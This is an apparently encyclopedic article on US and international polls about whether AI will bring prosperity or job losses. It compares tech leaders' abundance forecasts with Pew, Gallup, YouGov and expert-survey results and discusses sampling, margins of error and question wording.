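# Public opinion polls on whether AI will bring prosperity or job loss

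## What AI company leaders forecast and what the polls ask

Public opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) and the economy record how people expect the technology to affect national wealth, employment and their own lives. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, began asking Americans in 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Gallup, Ipsos and other polling firms have also surveyed people in the United States and abroad. A majority that expects job losses can be wrong, and so can a chief executive's forecast.

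An abundance forecast is a prediction by an AI company leader that AI will make goods, services and income plentiful for nearly everyone. The best-known ones come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI. The four agree far more about AI's effect on wealth than about its effect on jobs.

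### The forecasts

Musk's forecasts go furthest. At the Viva Technology conference in 2024 he suggested that a "universal high income" would sustain a world where nobody needs to work, and said "There would be no shortage of goods or services." By January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, he was predicting that work would be optional and money irrelevant in 10 to 20 years, assuming AI and robotics keep improving. On 17 April he posted on X that federal "Universal HIGH INCOME" cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reports his argument that the cheques would not cause inflation, because robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the cheques increased the supply of money. In June, around the stock market listing that made him the first trillionaire, he was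 still predicting that money would one day not matter, according to Fortune (2026). Musk thus assumes that AI will take jobs, and relies on the government to turn the result into prosperity.

Hassabis told *Wired* in 2025 that "if everything goes well" the world should enter "an era of radical abundance, a kind of golden era" (Fortune, 2025). He expects this to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the whole range of mental work. In February 2026 he repeated the phrase "radical abundance" to *Fortune*, but said a turbulent decade of transition would come first (Lichtenberg, 2026). He is vaguer about jobs than the others and apparently expects displacement to take longer. When Bloomberg asked him at Davos in January 2026 about Amodei's five-year forecast of job displacement, he answered "my view on that would be a lot longer", according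 to Stellar Moments' account of the interview. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that later in 2026 he narrowed his estimate for the arrival of AGI to two or three years. He has not given a matching estimate for its effect on employment.

Altman's statements are harder to reconcile. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog essay of June 2025, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s (quoted in Tech Economy). He also warned of "whole classes of jobs going away", but said the world would be getting richer so fast that it could consider policies it never could before (reprinted in NE Herald). OpenAI proposed some of those policies in April 2026. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) lists a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth, a shift of taxes from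 payrolls to capital gains, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Seven weeks later, Altman said that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

These can be consistent if Altman expects a rough few years followed by new kinds of work. In December 2025 he warned about the near future but called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They named shared gains as a goal and said that such a future "will not happen automatically". In July, according to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, Altman told a YouTube interviewer that the four-hour work week had never arrived and that people would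 be busier in a world with superintelligence. His newest statement, about a "new renaissance", concerns scientific discovery and does not address employment (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2 December 2026).

Amodei is the one who predicts both great wealth and large job losses. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he repeated the jobs forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that the economy might sustain growth of 10–20% a year, which would double its size every four to seven years.

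Amodei's argument starts with the usual example of farming. As machines took over more of the work, farm workers first became more productive and then moved to factories and offices, so a country where 90% of people once lived on farms kept full employment. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It covers such a wide range of mental work that a junior analyst pushed out of finance would find jobs in consulting and law disappearing at the same time, and AI would also be good at any new jobs that appeared. Within each occupation, it seems to overtake weaker workers first and then stronger ones, which is hard to escape by learning a different trade. And developers fix its weaknesses within months, whereas the limits of older machines left work for people. Amodei accepts the standard reply that businesses adopt technology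 slowly, and says it is why he allowed up to five years, but he thinks slow adoption will only delay the job losses.

By June the tone had changed somewhat. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave no percentage for jobs and spoke of "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss". He warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where growth comes easily but is hard to share. He also said that he issues these warnings so that governments and firms can prevent the outcome, which means they are not quite forecasts.

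Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Amodei, his chief executive, had already agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so the two disagree less than Fortune (2026) suggested when it presented them as being in sharp tension. In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that output rises in all three, while knowledge workers may face flat wages or lose their jobs. Euronews put the most dramatic combination in its headline, *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

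### Why "prosperity or job loss" is several questions

Each of these forecasts combines claims that pollsters usually ask about separately. Questions about the national economy concern total output or general economic health. Questions about the number of jobs concern the country's workforce, and a respondent may answer them quite differently from questions about his or her own job. Questions about personal benefit are broader still, since a person might gain from better medicine or cheaper services without earning more. Polls on expected winners and losers cover who receives the gains.

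A person can expect both economic growth and fewer jobs without contradiction. Output equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 40% and employers cut 10% of jobs. Output is then 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 times what it was, so the economy has grown by 26% with 10% fewer workers. The remaining workers would not necessarily earn more. If a machine can do everything a worker does, employers have little reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs, and the income from the extra output goes to whoever owns the machines. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 cites economic models whose results range from modest productivity growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse.

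People can also consistently expect AI to eliminate jobs in their country without expecting to lose their own. If everyone knew that AI would eliminate one job in five, and which ones, every respondent should say that jobs will disappear, but only a fifth of workers should say that theirs will. A gap between the two answers might come from wishful thinking, but the gap alone does not establish that.

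A poll question that put "prosperity" and "job loss" at opposite ends of one scale would have no answer that fits Amodei's forecast. Altman might also find a question about economic growth hard to answer. In March 2026, according to Fortune, he predicted that gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" because intelligence would become so cheap. Someone who agreed with him could tell a pollster that AI will shrink the economy and still expect to live better.

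Forecasts and poll answers are also hard to compare when they assume different conditions or cover different periods. Hassabis's golden era depends on everything going well, and Musk's depends on cheques that no government has promised. A respondent who thinks AI could make everyone rich, but doubts that Congress would share the money, may tell a pollster that AI will do her no good. She could agree with Musk about the technology and disagree only about politics. It is also hard to tell from an answer about the next 20 years whether a respondent agrees with a forecast for the next five.

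### Panels and margins of error

A poll of 1,400 people can describe more than 250 million American adults only if the pollster chose the 1,400 nearly at random. Many pollsters now use a probability-based panel, a group of regular respondents recruited by random sampling, so that nearly every adult had a chance of selection. Typically the pollster mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, and the people who join answer online surveys several times a year. An opt-in panel, which is cheaper and quicker, consists of people who signed themselves up, often through an advertisement or a rewards site.

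Pollsters weight both kinds of sample, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so that the mix of ages, education levels and so on matches the population. Weighting can make up for having too few young men, but it can't help if the young men who join survey sites differ from those who don't, or if they click at random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, by the economist Roser (2026), gives an extreme case. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust never happened. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the question, the figure was 3%.

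The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for chance in who was sampled, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion splits evenly, at 1.8 points for about 3,000 respondents and 5 points for about 380. This is why figures for a single age group or party are much less precise than national ones. Weighting widens the margin a little.

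The change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because chance affects both. If each poll has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so a fall from 40% to 36% is larger than chance would usually produce. If each has a margin of 5 points, the margin on the change is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the same fall could easily be noise. Even when opinion has not changed, roughly one comparison in 20 will exceed the margin, so a pollster who tracks 40 questions should expect about two false alarms.

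This arithmetic does not account for badly worded questions or for people who refuse to take part because of their views. It also does not properly apply to opt-in panels, because their samples are not random.

### What wording does to the answer

In November 2026, Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five surveys to see how much American opinion on AI depends on the question asked. All five were probability-based and weighted to match the adult population.

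| Survey, 2026 | Dates | Adults | How they answered | Margin by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Telephone, random numbers | 2.6 points |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Online panel | 1.7 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Online panel | 2.7 points |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Online panel | 1.7 points |
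| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Online panel | 1.9 points |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five polls, but the size of the lead varies. Pew found 52% more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. It also offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Quinnipiac, polling in the same country within a few months of Pew, found 55% expecting more harm than good and 34% expecting more good than harm, a ratio of about three to two.

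The negative shares are almost equal, at 52% and 55%, so the results differ almost entirely in their positive shares. A middle option may mostly draw people who would otherwise lean towards "more good", and Gallup's survey, which also had a 9% positive share, is consistent with this. But "excited" is also a stronger word than "good", and a person can easily expect AI to be useful without being excited about it. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to put each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

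The negative lead in each poll is too large to be explained by chance. The margin of error on the gap between two answers in the same survey is wider than the margin on one answer, because a respondent who switches sides changes both figures. Even so, the simple random-sample formula gives a margin of about 5 points for Quinnipiac's 21-point gap and about 2 points for Pew's 43-point gap. Strong opinions were also more often negative in the Ipsos survey, where 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

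These questions are about AI in general, though. Someone may be more concerned than excited because of faked videos or chatbots' effects on children and still expect the economy to grow, so the six-to-one lead for concern doesn't measure how many people reject the abundance forecasts.

Pew's question has changed slightly. In 2021 it included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", with recognising speech or pictures as examples; the later version refers only to artificial intelligence. Pew kept the same answer options and reports the results as one trend, in which the ratio of concerned to excited respondents has grown from about 2:1. The new wording might account for a few points of that change, but it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

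## What Americans expect in repeated national polls

Our World in Data points out that long-run comparable data is rare because most surveys on AI ask a question only once. A one-off survey can still be informative if it asks the same people several questions. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pew asked 11,004 adults about AI in the workplace. Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reported in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* that 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years. Only 28% expected a major impact on themselves, and about half expected a minor impact or none.

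Some of that gap may exist because people assume that trouble happens to others. But Pew asked all adults, including retired people, whom workplace AI can hardly affect, and people in their late fifties who will stop working long before the 20 years are up. A major impact also need not be a bad one. When Pew asked about help and harm at the end of 2022, more people expected AI to mostly hurt workers than to mostly help them. They were almost evenly divided about themselves, with 16% expecting more help than harm, 15% more harm than help, and 30% an equal amount of each. The largest group, 38%, was not sure.

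### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about their concern and excitement over AI six times. The table combines the national results with the age breakdown from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More excited (%) | Equally both (%) | More concerned (%) | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
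|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came in the eight months or so between the second and third surveys, and the figure has stayed within two points since then. The spread of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although the polls don't test it. The change of wording after 2021 explains little of the rise. In the results published by Pew Research Center (2026), concern moved by one point when Pew dropped the older wording, and the 14-point jump came between two surveys with identical wording.

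Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 because two large shifts cancel out. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Pew's commentary is about the young adults, but the fall among the older group is almost as large. If about a quarter of the 2026 respondents were aged 50 to 64, the margin of error for that group is between 3 and 4 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The share of the older group who are more excited than concerned only rose from 7% to 8%, so most of the movement must have been into the middle answer. The two groups may have moved in opposite directions because the older one has fewer working years left to lose, but that is only a guess.

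All these figures come from people who agreed to join a panel. Pew invited 4,069 panel members to the June 2026 survey and 86% answered, but Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. If people who avoid surveys also tend to distrust technology, Pew's figures will understate concern. This bias probably affects each wave about equally, which makes the changes over time more reliable than the levels.

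Party makes little difference to whether Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned, counting independents who lean towards each party. The parties differ far more on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties may have drawn apart in the 15 months between the polls, or Republicans may be as uneasy about AI as Democrats but have milder harms in mind. The parties were closer on the speed of development. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

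### The number of jobs

Pew first asked in August 2024 whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the U.S. "over the next 20 years". The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% then to 71% in June 2026, well beyond the margin of error, while the share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. The increase seems to have come from people who had expected little difference, whose share fell from 14% to 10%, and from the unsure, whose share fell from 16% to 14%.

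General concern about AI rose by only one point over the same two years, so it doesn't fully explain the shift on jobs. People who were already worried in 2024 may have become more specific about why.

Opinion on this question also shifted most among young adults. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. The share rose from 66% to 74% among those aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over.

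Gallup, which polls on business and society each year with Bentley University, asks about the next 10 years instead of 20. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs in May 2026, up from 73% in 2025. The figure had been 75% before it dipped in 2025, so about a third of the one-year rise was a recovery. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. A 13-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even if Gallup interviewed only a few hundred people in that age group each year. Pew's separate sample shows nearly the same shift from nearly the same starting point. Since Pew's 61% dates from 2024 and Gallup's 62% from 2025, much of the change probably happened after the spring of 2025.

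Two other polls in early 2026 found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In February, 63% said so in YouGov's regular poll for *The Economist*, which uses an opt-in panel (YouGov, 2026). In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at about seven in ten.

| Poll, 2026 | Period | Fewer jobs (%) | More jobs (%) | Any other answer, or none (%) |
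|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 20 years | 71 | 5 | 24 |
| Bentley-Gallup, May | 10 years | 79 | 6 | 15 |
| Economist/YouGov, February | Not stated | 63 | 7 | 30 |

The 6% for Gallup comes from Semafor. The pollsters agree closely on how few people expect AI to add jobs, but differ on how many expect it to remove them. More people expect losses within 10 years than within 20, which seems odd at first. Some may think that jobs will disappear and then come back, as Altman's remarks about the long term suggest. A simpler explanation is that Pew lets people answer "not sure", and 14% did. Without them, 83% of Pew's respondents expected fewer jobs, and the same calculation raises YouGov's figure from 63% to 77%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how easily each pollster lets people avoid a prediction, and there is little sign that the time span matters.

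The polls also differ on which age group is most pessimistic. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, was the most pessimistic. In Gallup's poll, 84% of people aged 45 to 59 were pessimistic, compared with 75% of those under 30. The safest conclusion is that young adults are no longer more hopeful about jobs than older adults, as they once were.

The 79% who answered "fewer" agree only on direction, because none of these questions asks how many jobs will be lost. Someone who expects employment to fall by 1% would give the same answer as someone who expects it to fall by 40%. Gallup's results on what AI can do hint that many respondents expect something less severe than Amodei's forecast. Since 2023, the share who think AI is worse than people has fallen by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed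 their minds now rate AI about equal to people rather than better. An employer might still replace a worker with a machine that is only as good, if it is cheaper.

In a September 2026 poll, eight in ten adults thought protecting US workers should be a government priority. Labow (2026) reported the result in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* for AP-NORC, the polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

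### Their own jobs

Gallup has asked workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete in the near future. The share who do was fairly flat until it rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, Marketplace (2023) reported. Until then, workers without college degrees had always been the most worried. Even in 2023, Gallup (2023) found more workers worried about losing benefits (31%) or pay (24%). In September 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) put the share worried about obsolescence at 27%, up seven points from a year before and a new high (dpa-AFX, 2026).

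The one-year jump is less certain than the 12-point rise since 2021. According to Gallup (2026), the August poll reached 1,200 adults by telephone, of whom 507 had jobs. Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 points for the full sample, compared with 2.8 from the simple formula, so its weighting and other adjustments widen the margin by roughly 40%. With the same increase, the margin for the 507 workers is about 5.5 points. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the margin on the one-year change is around 7 points, as big as the change itself.

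Gallup's February 2026 survey of workers, part of a second series, also found more alarm about technology replacing their jobs (Sanders, 2026). In that survey, 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (LatestLY, 2026). It makes sense that this is lower than 27%, because people also worry about things they consider unlikely.

If everyone in the 18% turned out to be right about their own job, technology would eliminate nearly one job in five by early 2031. If those people then found no other work, unemployment would be in the range that Amodei forecast. The personal answers are therefore hardly reassuring when added up. They look less alarming than the 79% who expect fewer jobs nationally because almost anyone with a mild worry can answer "fewer" to the national question.

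Workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year, according to *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026), which draws on four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. Makridis concludes that using AI raises anxiety except where management is well structured. Part of the pattern could also come from the jobs themselves, since people use AI most where it can do most of the work. Regular users may well still think better of AI in general than other people do. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of all adults expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves.

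Far fewer workers report having already lost a job. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 employed adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026, and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had landed a job that did not exist before AI, such as data labeller, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement. Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported losing a job.

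The survey excluded everyone who was out of work at the time, which limits what it can show about job loss. Official unemployment was 4.1%, so if half of the unemployed had lost a job to AI, the share for the whole labour force would be about 5% instead of 3%. If all of them had, it would be about 7%. These estimates leave out people who gave up looking for work, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking. The survey also couldn't measure jobs that employers never advertised, which may be the larger effect on people leaving school or college. Because everyone in the sample had a job, the survey captured gains more reliably than losses, so it would be a mistake to subtract 3% from 6% to get a net gain.

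The poll could also overstate job losses. A few careless answers from YouGov's opt-in panel would barely change a result of 63% but could account for much of a result of 3%. Workers may also misjudge why they were laid off. Dixon's numbers are good evidence that AI had not yet displaced a large share of American workers, but they can't reliably show whether the true share is 1% or 5%.

In an August 2026 survey of young adults by Axios and Generation Lab, a polling firm, more than a quarter said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Even a low rate of job loss could produce this result, which seems to clash with the findings above. If 3% of workers had lost a job to AI, and the losses fell at random, a young worker with nine working friends would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of saying yes.

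### Growth without jobs?

The polls conflict most sharply over economic growth. CivicScience, an online polling firm, questioned more than 7,300 adults between 1 and 26 October 2026 for a new monthly index with Axios. Of the index's six statements about AI, only "AI will lead to faster economic growth" had a positive net score (the percentage of positive responses minus the percentage of negative ones), at +10. The net score for creating more jobs was −30.4. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, took this to mean that Americans expect growth without employment. Yet in February only 16% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the economy, while 45% expected a negative effect and 24% an equal mix, for a net score of −29.

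The date explains little of this. YouGov found no significant change in answers to its economic question between September 2025 and February 2026, and similar results in March. For the date to explain it, opinion would have had to swing nearly 40 points toward optimism in the next seven months, and other polls from that period show no such shift. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

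Wording is a more likely explanation. The CivicScience statement is about growth, while a person asked by YouGov about the "overall effect on the economy" might reasonably also think of layoffs, prices and inequality. Someone who expects Amodei's combination of fast growth and high unemployment could agree with the CivicScience statement and give YouGov a negative answer. The format also matters, because some respondents will agree with almost any statement. Including a middle option matters too. ABC's question about society left almost nobody in the middle and had a net score of −15. YouGov's March question about society had a middle answer, which 27% chose, and its net score was −31.

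Comparing the two polls on jobs as well roughly shows how much of the gap comes from their wording about the economy.

| Poll, 2026 | Net score on the economy | Net score on jobs | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-CivicScience, October | +10 | −30 | 40 points |
| Economist/YouGov, February | −29 | −56 | 27 points |

CivicScience's respondents were 39 points more favourable than YouGov's on the economy and 26 points more favourable on jobs, even though the two jobs questions were similar. The gap on jobs could come from the different samples, the agree-or-disagree format, or both. If the same causes account for 26 points of the gap on the economy, only 13 points remain for the difference between "growth" and "the economy". This estimate is rough, because the jobs questions don't match exactly. A person could agree that AI will "create more jobs" while thinking that it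 will destroy even more. Still, the estimate suggests that the wording about the economy explains less of the conflict than general differences between the two surveys do. CivicScience's large sample doesn't settle which survey to believe, since neither firm drew its respondents at random.

In both polls, Americans are less pessimistic about the economy than about jobs. The evidence that they are actually optimistic about growth, as the phrase "jobless boom" implies, is a modest positive score in one online survey.

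It is also impossible to tell from two net scores how many people expect both growth and job losses. If every CivicScience respondent had taken a side on both statements, about 55% would have agreed on growth and about 65% would have rejected the idea of more jobs, so between 20% and 55% would have done both. Neutral answers could lower that minimum. Young adults are the most likely to expect both. In YouGov's May poll, they were more likely than older people to believe that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone and to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

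## AI experts and the public compared, and who is expected to gain

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about its economic effects than other Americans, but in both groups, more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. The fullest comparison comes from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, which reports two surveys from 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel between 12 and 18 August, and 1,013 AI experts between 14 August and 31 October.

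To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 and 2024, then looked up email addresses for those living in the United States. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so many of these experts may never have built an AI system. No reliable figures exist for the makeup of the whole field, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match it, and the results represent only those who replied.

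| Answer, 2024 | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the economy over 20 years | 69 | 21 |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs over 20 years | 73 | 23 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| AI will lead to more jobs over 20 years | 19 | 5 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74 | 17 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
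| I am extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI data, cites a 50-point gap between experts and the public "on jobs alone", but the question was about how people do their jobs. On the number of jobs, the gap was 25 points.

Among the experts, 69% were positive about the economy and 39% expected fewer jobs, so between 8% and 39% held both views. Amodei's combination of growth and job losses therefore had some support among them.

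AI experts and the public gave much more similar answers when Pew asked about particular occupations. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* with Stanford's chart of the same survey.

| Occupation | Experts expecting fewer jobs (%) | Public expecting fewer jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73 | 73 |
| Truck drivers | 62 | 33 |
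| Journalists | 60 | 59 |
| Lawyers | 38 | 23 |
| Musicians | 35 | 45 |
| Teachers | 31 | 43 |
| Medical doctors | 18 | 28 |

Pew also asked about factory workers, software engineers and mental health therapists, and experts and the public differed by seven points or less on each. Averaged over all ten occupations, about 45% of both groups expected fewer jobs. The experts may still have been more confident that new jobs would replace the lost ones, since a third of them expected AI to make little difference to the total number of jobs, compared with 14% of the public. But the ten occupations aren't a cross-section of the economy, so the experts may instead have been more hopeful about the jobs Pew left out.

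### Why the experts are more optimistic

The public answered "not sure" more often than the experts, but this explains very little of the gap between the two groups. When asked about the number of jobs, 16% of the public and 10% of the experts were unsure. Excluding them, 76% of the public and 43% of the experts expected fewer jobs, which widens the gap from 25 points to 33. On personal benefit, a third of the public was unsure. Among people who expected either benefit or harm, 84% of the experts and 36% of the public expected benefit, still a gap of 48 points.

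Self-interest is a more plausible explanation for why experts are more optimistic than the public. Among experts at private companies, 63% thought AI would be good for the United States, compared with 55% of those at universities and 17% of the public. If commercial interest were the main cause, the academics' views should have been much closer to the public's. But academics' careers and research grants also depend on AI, so the comparison doesn't rule out a broader self-interest.

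Pew Research Center found that 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost as many as the 59% of the public, so trust in the industry does not seem to explain the experts' optimism. Among experts, 60% of those at universities and 39% of those at companies lacked confidence.

The experts may have been right that AI would benefit them personally. A machine-learning researcher in 2024 had scarce skills in a booming field and could reasonably expect to gain, even if workers such as cashiers did not. The 52-point gap between experts and the public on this question need not reflect any disagreement about what AI will do to the country.

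The experts' views differed more by gender than by employer. Among male experts, 74% expected AI to be good for the economy and 63% expected it to be good for the country as a whole, compared with 57% and 36% of female experts. Female experts were still far more positive than women in general, 12% of whom thought AI would be good for the country. The overall results suggest that roughly seven in ten of the experts were men, which raised the averages a little. With equal numbers of men and women, about 66% of the experts would have been positive about the economy instead of 69%.

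The choice of experts matters much more. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, recruited in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. They found that 51% of the practitioners expected AI's future effect on society to be negative, whereas only 15% of Pew's experts expected a negative effect on the United States. Loakman and Lin used a small convenience sample and a differently worded question, so their result can't correct Pew's figure. But it suggests that a survey of "AI experts" can produce optimistic or pessimistic results depending on who replies. The gap between the public and the experts was more similar across the two surveys. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 77% of the public expected a negative effect, 26 points more than the practitioners,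 and the gap in Pew's survey was 20 points.

Knowledge probably accounts for some of the disagreement, most plausibly over truck drivers, where experts may have known more about progress in self-driving vehicles. Knowing how AI works is less clearly useful for predicting whether displaced workers will find other jobs, because that depends on labour markets. Knowledge is also hard to separate from enthusiasm, because people who think a technology is worthwhile are more likely to spend years studying it. Three in ten of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their views did not differ significantly from other people's. However, there were only about 64 of them, so the survey could have detected only a large difference.

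### Newer surveys of experts

Pew's expert figures are two years old. Stanford's 2026 report still relies on them, which suggests that nobody had repeated the survey by then. The public has since become more pessimistic about jobs. In June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs. If the experts' views had not changed, the gap between them and the public would have grown from 25 points to 32. However, Just Capital (2026), which polls the public, investors and corporate leaders every quarter, reported growing public confidence in AI's business and economic benefits.

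The most regular source of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to Stanford HAI, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. (Stanford's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80%, which conflicts with its own text and chart.) When the two groups' forecasts of AI capabilities differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement about productivity may therefore be about how good AI will get and how much people will use it.

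*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast the economy as they expected it to develop, then under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

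| Median forecast | Economists (%) | AI experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 55.0 | 54.0 | 57.7 |

The large gap between the public and experts in Pew's survey is almost absent here. The public's growth forecasts are close to the experts', and if AI progresses rapidly, the public expects more people to stay in the labour force than either expert group does.

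One reason may be that these members of the public were unusual. They came from an online recruitment platform and earned $30 or $40 for a long forecasting exercise, so they were probably more patient and more interested in the subject than most people. Everyone also saw historical data before answering, which would tend to pull forecasts towards recent growth of about 2.4%. But both surveys could be right. A person who expects participation to fall from 62.6% to 60% could truthfully tell Pew that AI will mean fewer jobs and that they are very concerned about it, while an expert who expects the same fall calls AI's effect on the economy positive. Measuring how much of Pew's gap comes from people judging similar futures differently would require asking the same random sample both kinds of question.

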